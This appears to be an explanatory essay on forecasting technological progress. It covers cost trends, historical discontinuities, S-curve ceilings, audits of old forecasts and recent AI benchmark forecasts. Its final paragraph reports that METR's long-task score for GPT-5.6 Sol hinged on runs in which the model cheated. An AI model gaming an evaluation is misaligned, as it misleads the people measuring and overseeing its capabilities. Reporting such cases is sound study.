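Roadmaps and expert surveys cover only trends that somebody chose to forecast. Estimating how often trends break in general means collecting many of them, forecasting each from old data by the same rule, and measuring the errors. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and industrial chemicals. The cost of a transistor had fallen by about 39% a year, that of a solar module by about 10% and that of American milk by about 2%.

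### A test on 53 technologies

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, both at Oxford, worked with the natural logarithm of cost, because a steady percentage fall then becomes a straight line. If *y*(*t*) is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*, their basic model is

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *μ* is the *drift*, the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The last term, *n*(*t*), is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *K*, the *volatility*. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. Its shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, next year's cost starts from the higher level and doesn't return to the old trend line.

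Farmer and Lafond used the average of the last *m* yearly changes in cost as the drift, *μ*. To forecast *τ* years ahead, they added the drift to the latest cost, *y*(*t*), once for each year, which gives *y*(*t*) + *μτ*.

They tested this rule with hindcasts, forecasts that use only the data available at some past date. For each technology and each possible starting year, they used the preceding six years of costs (*m* = 5) to forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs. They used such a short window because many of the records had only 15 or 20 points.

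The errors in such a forecast come from new shocks, which accumulate, and from a wrong estimate of the drift, which does more damage the further ahead the forecaster looks. If the model is right, the expected value of (error ÷ *K*)² is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The lone *τ* represents the accumulated shocks, which more past data cannot reduce. The term *τ*²/*m* represents the error in the estimated drift, which shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction at the front accounts for estimating *K* from the same data. It equals 2 when *m* is 5 and is close to 1 for long records.

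The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to good years tending to follow good years and bad years bad ones. They added a parameter for this tendency and chose the value that best matched the errors, so the close fit is partly a result of that choice. The technologies' own records suggested a weaker effect. Still, a single value fit the errors at nearly all horizons for all 53 technologies together, which the fitting did not guarantee.

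Several of the 53 trends clearly changed course, and the forecast errors include the effect of those changes. Farmer and Lafond concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. But forecasts made more than 11 years ahead tended to slightly overestimate how fast costs would fall.

### Solar modules from 2013

In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes to work with, a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. A forecast for 2023, ten years ahead, goes as follows:

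1. The expected change in the logarithm is 10 × −0.10 = −1, which multiplies the cost by about 0.37 and gives $0.30.
2. The expected squared error is 32/30 × (10 + 100/33), or about 13.9, in units of *K*².
3. The typical error is the square root of 13.9 times 0.15, or about 0.56. This means a factor of 1.75 either way, so the price should probably lie between $0.17 and $0.53.
4. With the correction for good and bad runs of years, the typical error rises to about 0.73, and the range widens to between $0.15 and $0.62.

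With only five yearly changes in the record, the typical error in step 3 would have been 1.16, a factor of more than three in either direction, instead of 0.56. Module prices fell from roughly $0.25 to below $0.15 a watt during 2023, somewhat faster than the central forecast.

The corrected figures also give a rough estimate of how often trends break. Suppose a trend counts as broken if the logarithm of cost falls by less than half the forecast amount over ten years. In 2013, the chance of this for solar modules was about one in four, and the chance that they would be no cheaper in 2023 was about one in twelve.

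Solar was unusually erratic for its rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster tend to be more volatile, with volatility equal to about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly improvement rate. A technology that improves at 10% a year typically has a volatility of just under 0.10. With a record as long as solar's, such a technology would have about a one in seven chance of slowing by half over ten years, and about a one in sixty chance of making no progress.

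### Technologies without data

These odds are probably too favourable. Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies mainly because cost data existed, and people rarely record a product's price for decades unless it sells. Nobody has a price series for fusion power or human hibernation, and products abandoned after a few years leave records too short to test.

Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. One of these was American nuclear power, whose cost doubled or tripled while forecasters kept predicting about a third of the actual cost. Dropping such cases makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond judged improvement over the whole record. They could therefore have dropped a technology that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten, although a forecaster halfway through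 would have seen its cost falling.

Thirty-nine of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The test therefore mostly misses the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of making many of these products. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated the analysis with half the technologies removed at random, but that check cannot detect a bias that affects the whole set.

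The test covers only cost per unit. It would not have shown the break in the trend of processor clock speeds, because computing kept getting cheaper. The model also assumes a constant drift, so it cannot distinguish a trend that has ended from a run of bad years, or explain why a trend would end.

Other tests support the general result. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared several forecasting rules on a similar set of technologies. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles, did best, but continuing the trend over time did nearly as well. The two rules are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) extended the error estimates to Wright's law with 51 products and technologies. *Forecasting technological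 progress* (Lafond, 2025) surveyed a decade of this work. The main recent addition, on how widely people adopt a technology, bears on the solar power forecasts discussed below.

### Jumps ahead of the trend

A trend can also break upwards. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for such jumps to learn whether AI might improve in the same way. It calls a sudden jump a *discontinuity* and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives an example in which a measure has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new machine takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

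The result depends on the earlier rate the researchers assume. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they usually assumed either a straight line or exponential growth, and could start the trend at a recent change in pace. They therefore also called a jump *robust* if they judged it clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend.

The group examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had at least one robust jump of a century or more. Ten events caused these century-scale jumps. The table's last column gives a judgement, based mostly on the group's own accounts, of whether another trend or an earlier event gave warning.

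| Event | Measure | Size in years | Was there a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | None known |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | Yes, warships were growing ever faster |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Yes, telegraphs already worked on land |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Yes, the 1858 cable had worked for a month |
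| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of objects | 227 | None known |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a crossing | 351 | Yes, the range of aircraft |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | None known |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | No |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Yes, the speed and range of rockets |
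| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | Only a year's, from a related ceramic in 1986 |

Transatlantic flight is the clearest case of a foreseeable jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that the Wright brothers' first aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early aircraft flew only a few hundred feet, so their increasing speed did not affect the transatlantic record until an aircraft could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then aircraft were about four times as fast as ships.

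A forecaster could have predicted the jump in transatlantic speed, and its rough size, by plotting the range and speed of aircraft as well as the speed of ships, but not from ship speeds alone. The same reasoning applies to missiles. An unpowered projectile must travel at about 7,000 knots to land on the other side of the Atlantic, so the first rocket to reach that far was bound to be faster than every aircraft.

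Nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons by extending a trend. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from around half the power of TNT to twice, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. There was no trend in nuclear energy to extend either, because physicists had discovered fission so recently. By the time they understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one.

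The best available theory was a poor guide to progress in superconductors. The record temperature for superconductivity had risen by about 0.4 degrees a year since 1911, and physicists took a 1957 theory to mean that it could not go much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at around 30 kelvin, and a year later a related material worked above 90. The early ceramics therefore gave forecasters only a year's warning. Before then, a forecaster who trusted the theory would have ruled out 90 kelvin, and one who extended the trend would have expected it more than a century too late.

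AI Impacts regards its 32% as a loose upper bound on how common large jumps are. The group collected about ninety suggestions, many from people it had asked for examples of abrupt progress, and then studied cases for which it could find data (AI Impacts, 2019). This method probably favored trends with jumps. On the other hand, the group followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps there. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count, which found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It offers a guess that about four of these, or 8% of the technologies, would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard, and adds that even this might be too high.

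The largest jumps also tended to occur in measures that few people were trying to maximise. The 16 measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten or more years of progress, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. The Paris Gun shot higher than any gun before it, but it was inaccurate and carried little explosive. Even the first telegraph cable was faster than a ship only for messages of up to about 1,400 words.

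Some famous inventions caused no jump in the measured trend. Penicillin, which Ogburn's committee had left off its list in 1937, caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. It was not much more effective than the drug it replaced, but it was far less unpleasant to take. A forecaster who extended the curve of deaths could have done well without knowing about penicillin. AI Impacts also found no jump of ten years or more in the strength of chess programs or in the 2012 image-recognition results of AlexNet, a neural network that beat its competitors by a wide margin.

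### Growth that continued past its forecast end

Official solar forecasts repeatedly showed growth levelling off and were too low, unlike most of the failures in Kahn and Wiener's list. Farmer and Lafond compared one of them, the International Energy Agency's high-renewables scenario, with a simple extrapolation of past growth. In the scenario, solar panels would supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. The extrapolation suggested that solar power could reach 20% of all energy use, a much larger amount, by 2027.

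The extrapolation will fail badly, because solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. But the agency's figure looks far too low. Solar's share of electricity had been doubling about every three years, and even at half that pace it would pass 16% in the early 2030s. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend, and solar's cost has followed the trend while its output has fallen behind.

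One reason why forecasters set ceilings too low is that early data contain very little information about them. Adoption often follows an *S-curve*, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The commonest version is

*Q*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *Q*(*t*) is the amount in use in year *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the year when use reaches half the ceiling. While *Q* is still far below *L*, the curve is almost exactly exponential. If *k* is 0.3, doubling the ceiling and moving the halfway year back by 2.3 years leaves the early part of the curve practically unchanged. The data can therefore fit many different ceilings.

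In the Oxford thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated thousands of S-curves with a known ceiling, added noise and estimated the ceiling from the early part of each curve. When use had reached only 5% of its eventual level, the median estimate was about 40% of the true ceiling. The estimates remained too low until between 30% and 40% of the curve was visible.

This is a good explanation for pessimistic S-curve forecasts, but probably not for the International Energy Agency's forecasts, which start from current policy. It also doesn't justify a confident optimistic forecast. Wagenvoort's corrected estimate put solar capacity above 9,000 gigawatts in 2030, about five times the 2024 total. The correction worked well in simulations with little noise but less well as noise increased, and the solar data were about five times as noisy as the data in the main simulation.

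Pooling many technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs, gives a more cautious answer. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast that solar will supply about 85 petawatt-hours in 2050, similar to all the useful energy people consume today. Their 90% range is 18 to 290, a sixteenfold uncertainty even with a tested method. The forecasts rest on 120 historical cases. According to the thesis, only series that covered a complete S-curve were kept, so technologies that people abandoned halfway are again missing.

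The United Nations has made a similar mistake about birth rates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay from May 2026, describes a graph of countries where birth rates kept falling at a steady pace while each new UN projection showed the fall slowing. In the 2000s the UN's main projection assumed that every country would eventually settle at 1.85 children per woman. South Korea's rate was 0.72 in 2023.

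The UN was right that the fall in South Korea's fertility rate had to end. The rate was 1.24 in 2015, and at the pace of the following eight years it would have reached zero in about 2034. It has risen slightly since 2023. The UN's mistake was to expect the fall to stop at a level that seemed normal, without evidence that its causes were weakening. The essay argues that forecasters who expect a trend to end should be able to explain the process behind it, as an epidemiologist can when an infection is running out of people to infect. When they can't, the essay uses the Lindy rule, which assumes that a process will last, at the median, as long again as it already has.

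People who usually defend extrapolation sometimes forecast a limit. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) cites Baumgärtner and Farmer, who expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour and the cost of solar to keep falling exponentially, to between $3 and $15 in 2050. If they are right, extending the past trend in wind costs would give forecasts that are too low, and it would be premature to assume a floor for solar costs.

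### The airspeed record

The official record for aircraft speed rose for seven decades and then stopped. The rise was a series of S-curves. Astral Codex Ten describes three or four generations of engine, each improving until it neared its limits and the next replaced it.

In 1934 an Italian propeller seaplane reached 441 miles an hour. The Wright brothers had managed about 30 in 1903, so the record had risen by an average of about 13 miles an hour each year. Continuing that rate would have given a forecast of roughly 650 for 1950. The actual record that year was 671, but a jet held it. Propellers lose much of their thrust as their blade tips approach the speed of sound, and no piston-engined propeller aircraft has come close to 650 in level flight. The forecast would have been nearly right only because somebody invented the jet engine, which a forecaster could have failed to foresee and still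 made the same prediction.

According to AI Impacts, the Fairey Delta 2, a British supersonic jet, put the air speed record 19 years ahead of its trend in 1956, and the average gain rose from 16 to 129 miles an hour per year. In 1976 the American SR-71 Blackbird set a record of 2,193 miles an hour, which still stands. Had the record kept rising by 129 miles an hour each year, it would have passed 5,000 by 2000.

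The X-15, a rocket aircraft, had flown faster, reaching about 4,500 miles an hour in 1967, but it did not qualify for the record because a bomber had to carry it into the air. Developing it into an ordinary aircraft would have cost a great deal, and no government or airline wanted one enough to pay. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a good engineer could have worked out the limit of the existing engines and a good economist could have seen that nobody would fund the next kind.

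The shape of a long trend thus depends on when new technology arrives. If a new kind of engine takes over just as improvements to the old one slow down, the trend looks smooth. If the new engine arrives with a large advantage, the trend jumps, as the transatlantic record did in 1919. If no replacement arrives, the trend breaks. Processor clock speeds, for example, stalled because nobody found a replacement for the ordinary transistor that could switch faster without overheating the chip.

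Failed forecasts are hard to count because one missing technology can make several forecasts wrong. In 1976, one forecaster might have expected travel at 5,000 miles an hour by 2000, and another might have expected hypersonic airliners by the same date. An auditor would call the first error a broken trend, while the second would look like an unrealised invention. Both forecasts would have failed because the same aircraft was never built, so putting them in separate categories would count one failure twice.

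## Which failure was more common?

Kahn and Wiener, the RAND panels and the chip industry each had their own forecasting habits, so the failures on any one list may not be typical. Several researchers have pooled forecasts from many documents to get a broader sample. None classified the failures by cause, so their figures alone cannot establish which failure was more common, but they help show where forecasts fail most.

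### The pooled audits

Mullins's audit, which supplied the outcomes used in the RAND study, was much broader than that study. Her team extracted 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. All were for at least ten years ahead. The team established what had happened for 435 of them and left out the rest, mostly for lack of time or reliable data. By the 30% test, 152 of the 435 (35%) came true on time.

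| Method | Forecasts | Came true on time | Came true at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 68% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 70% |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 52% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 36% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. The last column is based on the number of events for which Mullins recorded a timing error, including twelve extreme cases that she dropped from her statistics.

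Of the 283 failed forecasts, 96 were of events that happened at the wrong time and 187 were of events that had not happened. Mullins concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but this can only apply to events that happened, because the others have no date to compare with the forecast. Many of the 187 were developments that forecasters had expected, so overall they overestimated what would happen more often than her conclusion suggests.

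Trend analysis did best, but the method may not be the reason, because the forecasters who used it had easier questions. Nearly all the quantitative trend forecasts came from a NASA survey and two United Nations projections, one of urban and rural population and one of agriculture. The expert forecasts came almost entirely from the RAND study, whose panels had to predict when developments such as artificial life and a universal language would arrive.

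A growing population will eventually reach most forecast figures, while a Moon base may never be built. The 30% test also favours quantities that grow steadily. It allows a forecast made in 1969 about 2000 to be off by nine years either way, so if a city grows by 2% a year, a forecast of its population could be about 20% too high and still pass.

The lead also depends on one document, the NASA survey, which supplied 19 of the 38 successes. Without it, the success rate for quantitative trends falls to 37%, about the same as for models. Even with the survey included, Mullins found a statistically significant lead only over scenarios and expert opinion. Those tests treat each forecast as independent, but 40 projections by the same UN statisticians share assumptions and tend to be right or wrong together.

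Mullins also co-wrote an earlier audit, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which reached similar conclusions about method. It found that, of nine forecast attributes tested, only the method and the time horizon affected accuracy. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years came true on time, compared with 14% of longer-range ones.

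Mullins found no such decline. The success rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The wider range of subjects does not explain the difference, because even the technology forecasts in her audit, which were all long-range, came true 37% of the time. The choice of documents probably affects the results a great deal.

The two audits also disagree about experts. Fye and colleagues found that expert methods produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, and concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. In Mullins's data, expert forecasts were the least likely to come true at any time. Almost all of them came from one study, so her result may reflect the questions the RAND panels were asked more than experts' ability.

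Kott and Perconti reported a much higher success rate in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s and early 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar advantage for forecasts about computing and communications.

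Kott and Perconti generously counted a forecast as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a fully tested system, even if nobody had bought it. They chose this rule because armies often wait for a war before they field new equipment. The rule suits a laboratory deciding what to research, but it means that lack of demand cannot make a forecast fail. Forecasts of Concorde and Google Glass would count as successes under it.

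Some failures on Kott and Perconti's list were certain from the start because the sources contradicted one another. One source predicted high-power lasers on combat aircraft, and another ruled out laser weapons on any ground or air platform. The source that ruled them out also predicted that networks would lack the capacity to distribute images on the battlefield, which resembles a premature ceiling. Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that all five sources missed, though they called such an omission "just as serious as an incorrect forecast".

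In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. According to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a section of a forecasting textbook, Wise sorted the predictions he could judge into 18 fields. The share that came true ranged from 18% of 22 forecasts about housing to 78% of 18 about new materials, and the median field scored 45%. No more than half of the materials forecasts in Albright's audit came true, so a field that is easy to forecast in one period may be hard in another.

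Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as unreliable as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. That finding is better evidence than the EUISS had for its view that people's responses are the hardest thing to foresee. Experts were little more accurate than non-experts, and expertise in the particular field made no difference.

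### Why it is hard to learn from old forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's audit for Open Philanthropy and was disappointed by how little he could learn from it. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) gives seven reasons why old forecasts are a poor guide to how well people can forecast, three of which matter most here.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. The RAND panels expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Mullins's team needed a moderate or large amount of interpretation to check 41% of the forecasts it verified. Even precise forecasts can be hard to score. A 1972 forecast said atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2006. The forecast was wrong as written, but it would pass the 30% test, which here allows an error of about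 eight years.

Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities. Getting half of their predictions right is a good result for forecasters who gave each a 50% chance, but a bad one for those who gave each 90%. Kahn and Wiener were unusual in saying roughly how confident they were.

Finally, there is usually no baseline to show how hard the questions were. Anyone can score well by predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. A fair test would compare the forecasters with a simple method on the same questions, such as extending a straight line through past data or polling educated people at the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem in his studies of political forecasts by offering fixed answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. With three possible answers, random guessing gives a baseline of one in three.

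Muehlhauser is not convinced by the random-guess baselines in the audits by Fye and Mullins. Mullins's baseline of 21% is clearly flawed because it treats every event as happening within 59 years, although 43% of the events in her sample had not happened. If the guesser also had a 43% chance of predicting an event that never happens, the baseline would fall to about 12%. Expert opinion, at 16%, would then be slightly better than chance instead of slightly worse.

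Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but her test checked only whether each method was significantly worse than a guess. Passing that test does not show that a method was better.

Muehlhauser's objections weaken comparisons of success rates more than they weaken a classification of failures. For example, we don't need a baseline to know that human hibernation never arrived or that no trend pointed towards it.

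### A more favourable reading

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* draws a more hopeful conclusion. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote it to answer people who dismissed long-range forecasts, including his own about AI, because past futurists had done badly. He asked the firm Arb Research to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions.

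Arb searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, Clarke was right in 47% of his predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov in 44% and Heinlein in 32%. Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014 and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones.

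Karnofsky argues that past forecasters were often overconfident, but that critics confuse this with being unable to make interesting predictions that had a reasonable chance of being right.

Arb also graded how difficult each prediction had been, and its top two grades were for predictions that went beyond the existing trend, were unusually detailed or had no trend behind them. Of these, 40% came true (25 of 62), compared with 45% of the rest. Overall, the writers seem to have lost little accuracy by departing from existing trends, but their results differed widely. Asimov and Clarke together got 24 of their 45 difficult predictions right, while Heinlein got one of 17. The graders knew how things had turned out, which may have affected their difficulty grades.

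Dan Luu, who graded the Wikipedia futurists, objects that Karnofsky rounds up at every step, whereas Luu counts near misses as misses. Treating all of Arb's ambiguous cases and near misses as failures would lower the three writers' combined score only from 44% to 37%.

His complaint about the grading is more serious. Arb marked one passage as right even though it consists of questions about computers in professional sport, and another even though it claims only that something "may well" happen. Luu did not regrade the whole set, so nobody knows how far a stricter standard would lower the scores.

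Luu also disputes Karnofsky's description of Ray Kurzweil's record as somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Karnofsky relied on a count in which 12% of all votes on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were "true". When Luu averaged the votes for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as true.

Luu is right about Kurzweil, and the grading problems he identifies make Karnofsky's percentages unreliable. But Luu accepts that the three writers did much better than the futurists he graded himself. Karnofsky's distinction between overconfidence and lack of ability also does not depend on the exact figures.

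### Three ways of counting

A researcher can count failed statements, count important developments, or weigh each failure by the harm it did. Each method gives a different answer.

| Way of counting | Broken trends | Unrealised inventions | Missed novelties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed statements (38 from Kahn and Wiener and the RAND study) | 8 to 13 | 25 to 30 | Cannot appear |
| Important developments of 1967–2000 (8) | Cannot appear | Cannot appear | 3 to 6 |
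| Harm to planners | Often large | Usually small | Usually small, occasionally extreme |

The two lists from the 1960s were meant to name new things. Among their failed forecasts, inventions that were never realised outnumber trends that stopped by a ratio of between two and four to one, depending on how the five doubtful cases involving energy are counted.

Lack of demand overlaps with both categories and accounts for perhaps eight of the 38 failures. Shoppers did not want the automated stores forecast in one item, and governments chose not to fund the crewed spaceflight forecast in the other seven. Those seven are also broken trends, so most of the trends that broke on these lists ended for lack of money, not because of a physical limit. In Japan, where expert panels did record reasons, they most often blamed technical problems.

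The balance probably changes when the count includes forecasts about subjects other than technology. More than half of the failures in Mullins's audit concerned population or the economy, and economic forecasts had the lowest success rate of any subject, at 18%. Forecasters in those fields usually start from measured trends and have few inventions to predict, so misjudged trends were probably the most common failure in her sample. Some forecasters will have expected a trend to continue when it didn't, and others will have expected it to reach a limit too soon. Separating the two errors would require comparing each failed forecast with the trend that preceded it.

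Of the eight important developments from 1967 to 2000, between 37.5% and 75% were missed novelties, depending on whether foreseeing only the function counts as a miss. This share cannot show that missed novelties were more common than broken trends, because the list includes only things that arrived and leaves out trends that stopped. Eight developments are also far too few for a reliable comparison, and choosing different ones would change the share greatly.

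The National Research Council committee argued that a forecast can succeed without being accurate, and that whether people can act on it matters more. By that standard, most unrealised inventions did planners little harm. Few people spend much on preparing for human hibernation until somebody shows that it works. Fusion power and missile defence are exceptions, since governments spent billions on both.

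Trends that stop can cost more than developments nobody foresaw, because planners commit money before they know the trend has ended. Until the early 1970s, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, which doubles demand in ten years. From 1973 to 1983 it rose by only about a quarter. A company that had built enough power stations for the doubling would have had over 50% more capacity than it needed. American utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactors they had ordered.

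Unforeseen developments do the most harm when they arrive faster than people can respond. A hospital that had not foreseen MRI could buy a scanner once scanners were on sale, so the failure did it little harm. Nuclear weapons came so soon after the discovery of fission that a country without its own programme could not catch up in time. Kott and Perconti had such cases in mind when they warned that a country could face a "catastrophic surprise".

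Trends that stopped therefore probably misled ordinary planners more often, but the worst single surprises came from new developments that forecasters missed. This judgement rests on a handful of cases, because none of these audits measured the consequences of the errors.

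## How have forecasts of AI gone wrong so far?

People who forecast AI usually learn within a year or two whether they were right, because companies release new models every few months and researchers score them on *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems with known answers. Most of the misses that forecasters have documented were underestimates of progress, but some were overestimates, especially for AI outside the laboratory.

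### The 2022 tournament

The fullest check is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers a contest that ran from June to October 2022. The contest's 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI or climate change, as well as *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent records in earlier contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

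Four of the 38 concerned the abilities of AI systems. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
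| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four questions were closely linked, because better language models raised all four results, so it is fairer to say that the superforecasters made one large mistake about the pace of AI than four separate ones. If the questions had been independent, the combined result would have had a probability of about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'.

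The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million.

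Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the rule. Many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, which favored the rule, so its success does not prove that it would have predicted the AI scores.

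Forecasts in an earlier contest were also too low. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well the best model would do on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. They expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Google's Minerva model scored about 50%. The forecasters were too low again the next year, but Steinhardt's own forecasts were good this time. The 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

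### METR's time horizon

A benchmark stops being useful as models approach 100%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, therefore uses a measure with no upper limit, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. It describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

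METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

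In March 2025 METR reported that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year with a 210-day doubling time and 6.5-fold with a 135-day one, so a forecast that extended the old trend would have been about half the actual result after one year.

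OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours that November. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, describes her January 2026 forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she went a little higher because progress seemed to be speeding up. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March she was guessing that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

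The figure of 12 hours is very uncertain. METR's 95% range ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Only 19 software tasks in the set would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The set includes too few tasks that the model fails, so the test can't locate the model's limit. Since May 2026, METR has warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

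By June, the scoring rules affected METR's results more than the model being tested did. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures gave a score of 11.3 hours and counting them as successes gave more than 270, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The lower figure is slightly below Opus 4.6's score from four months earlier, and the higher one is more than twenty times that score.

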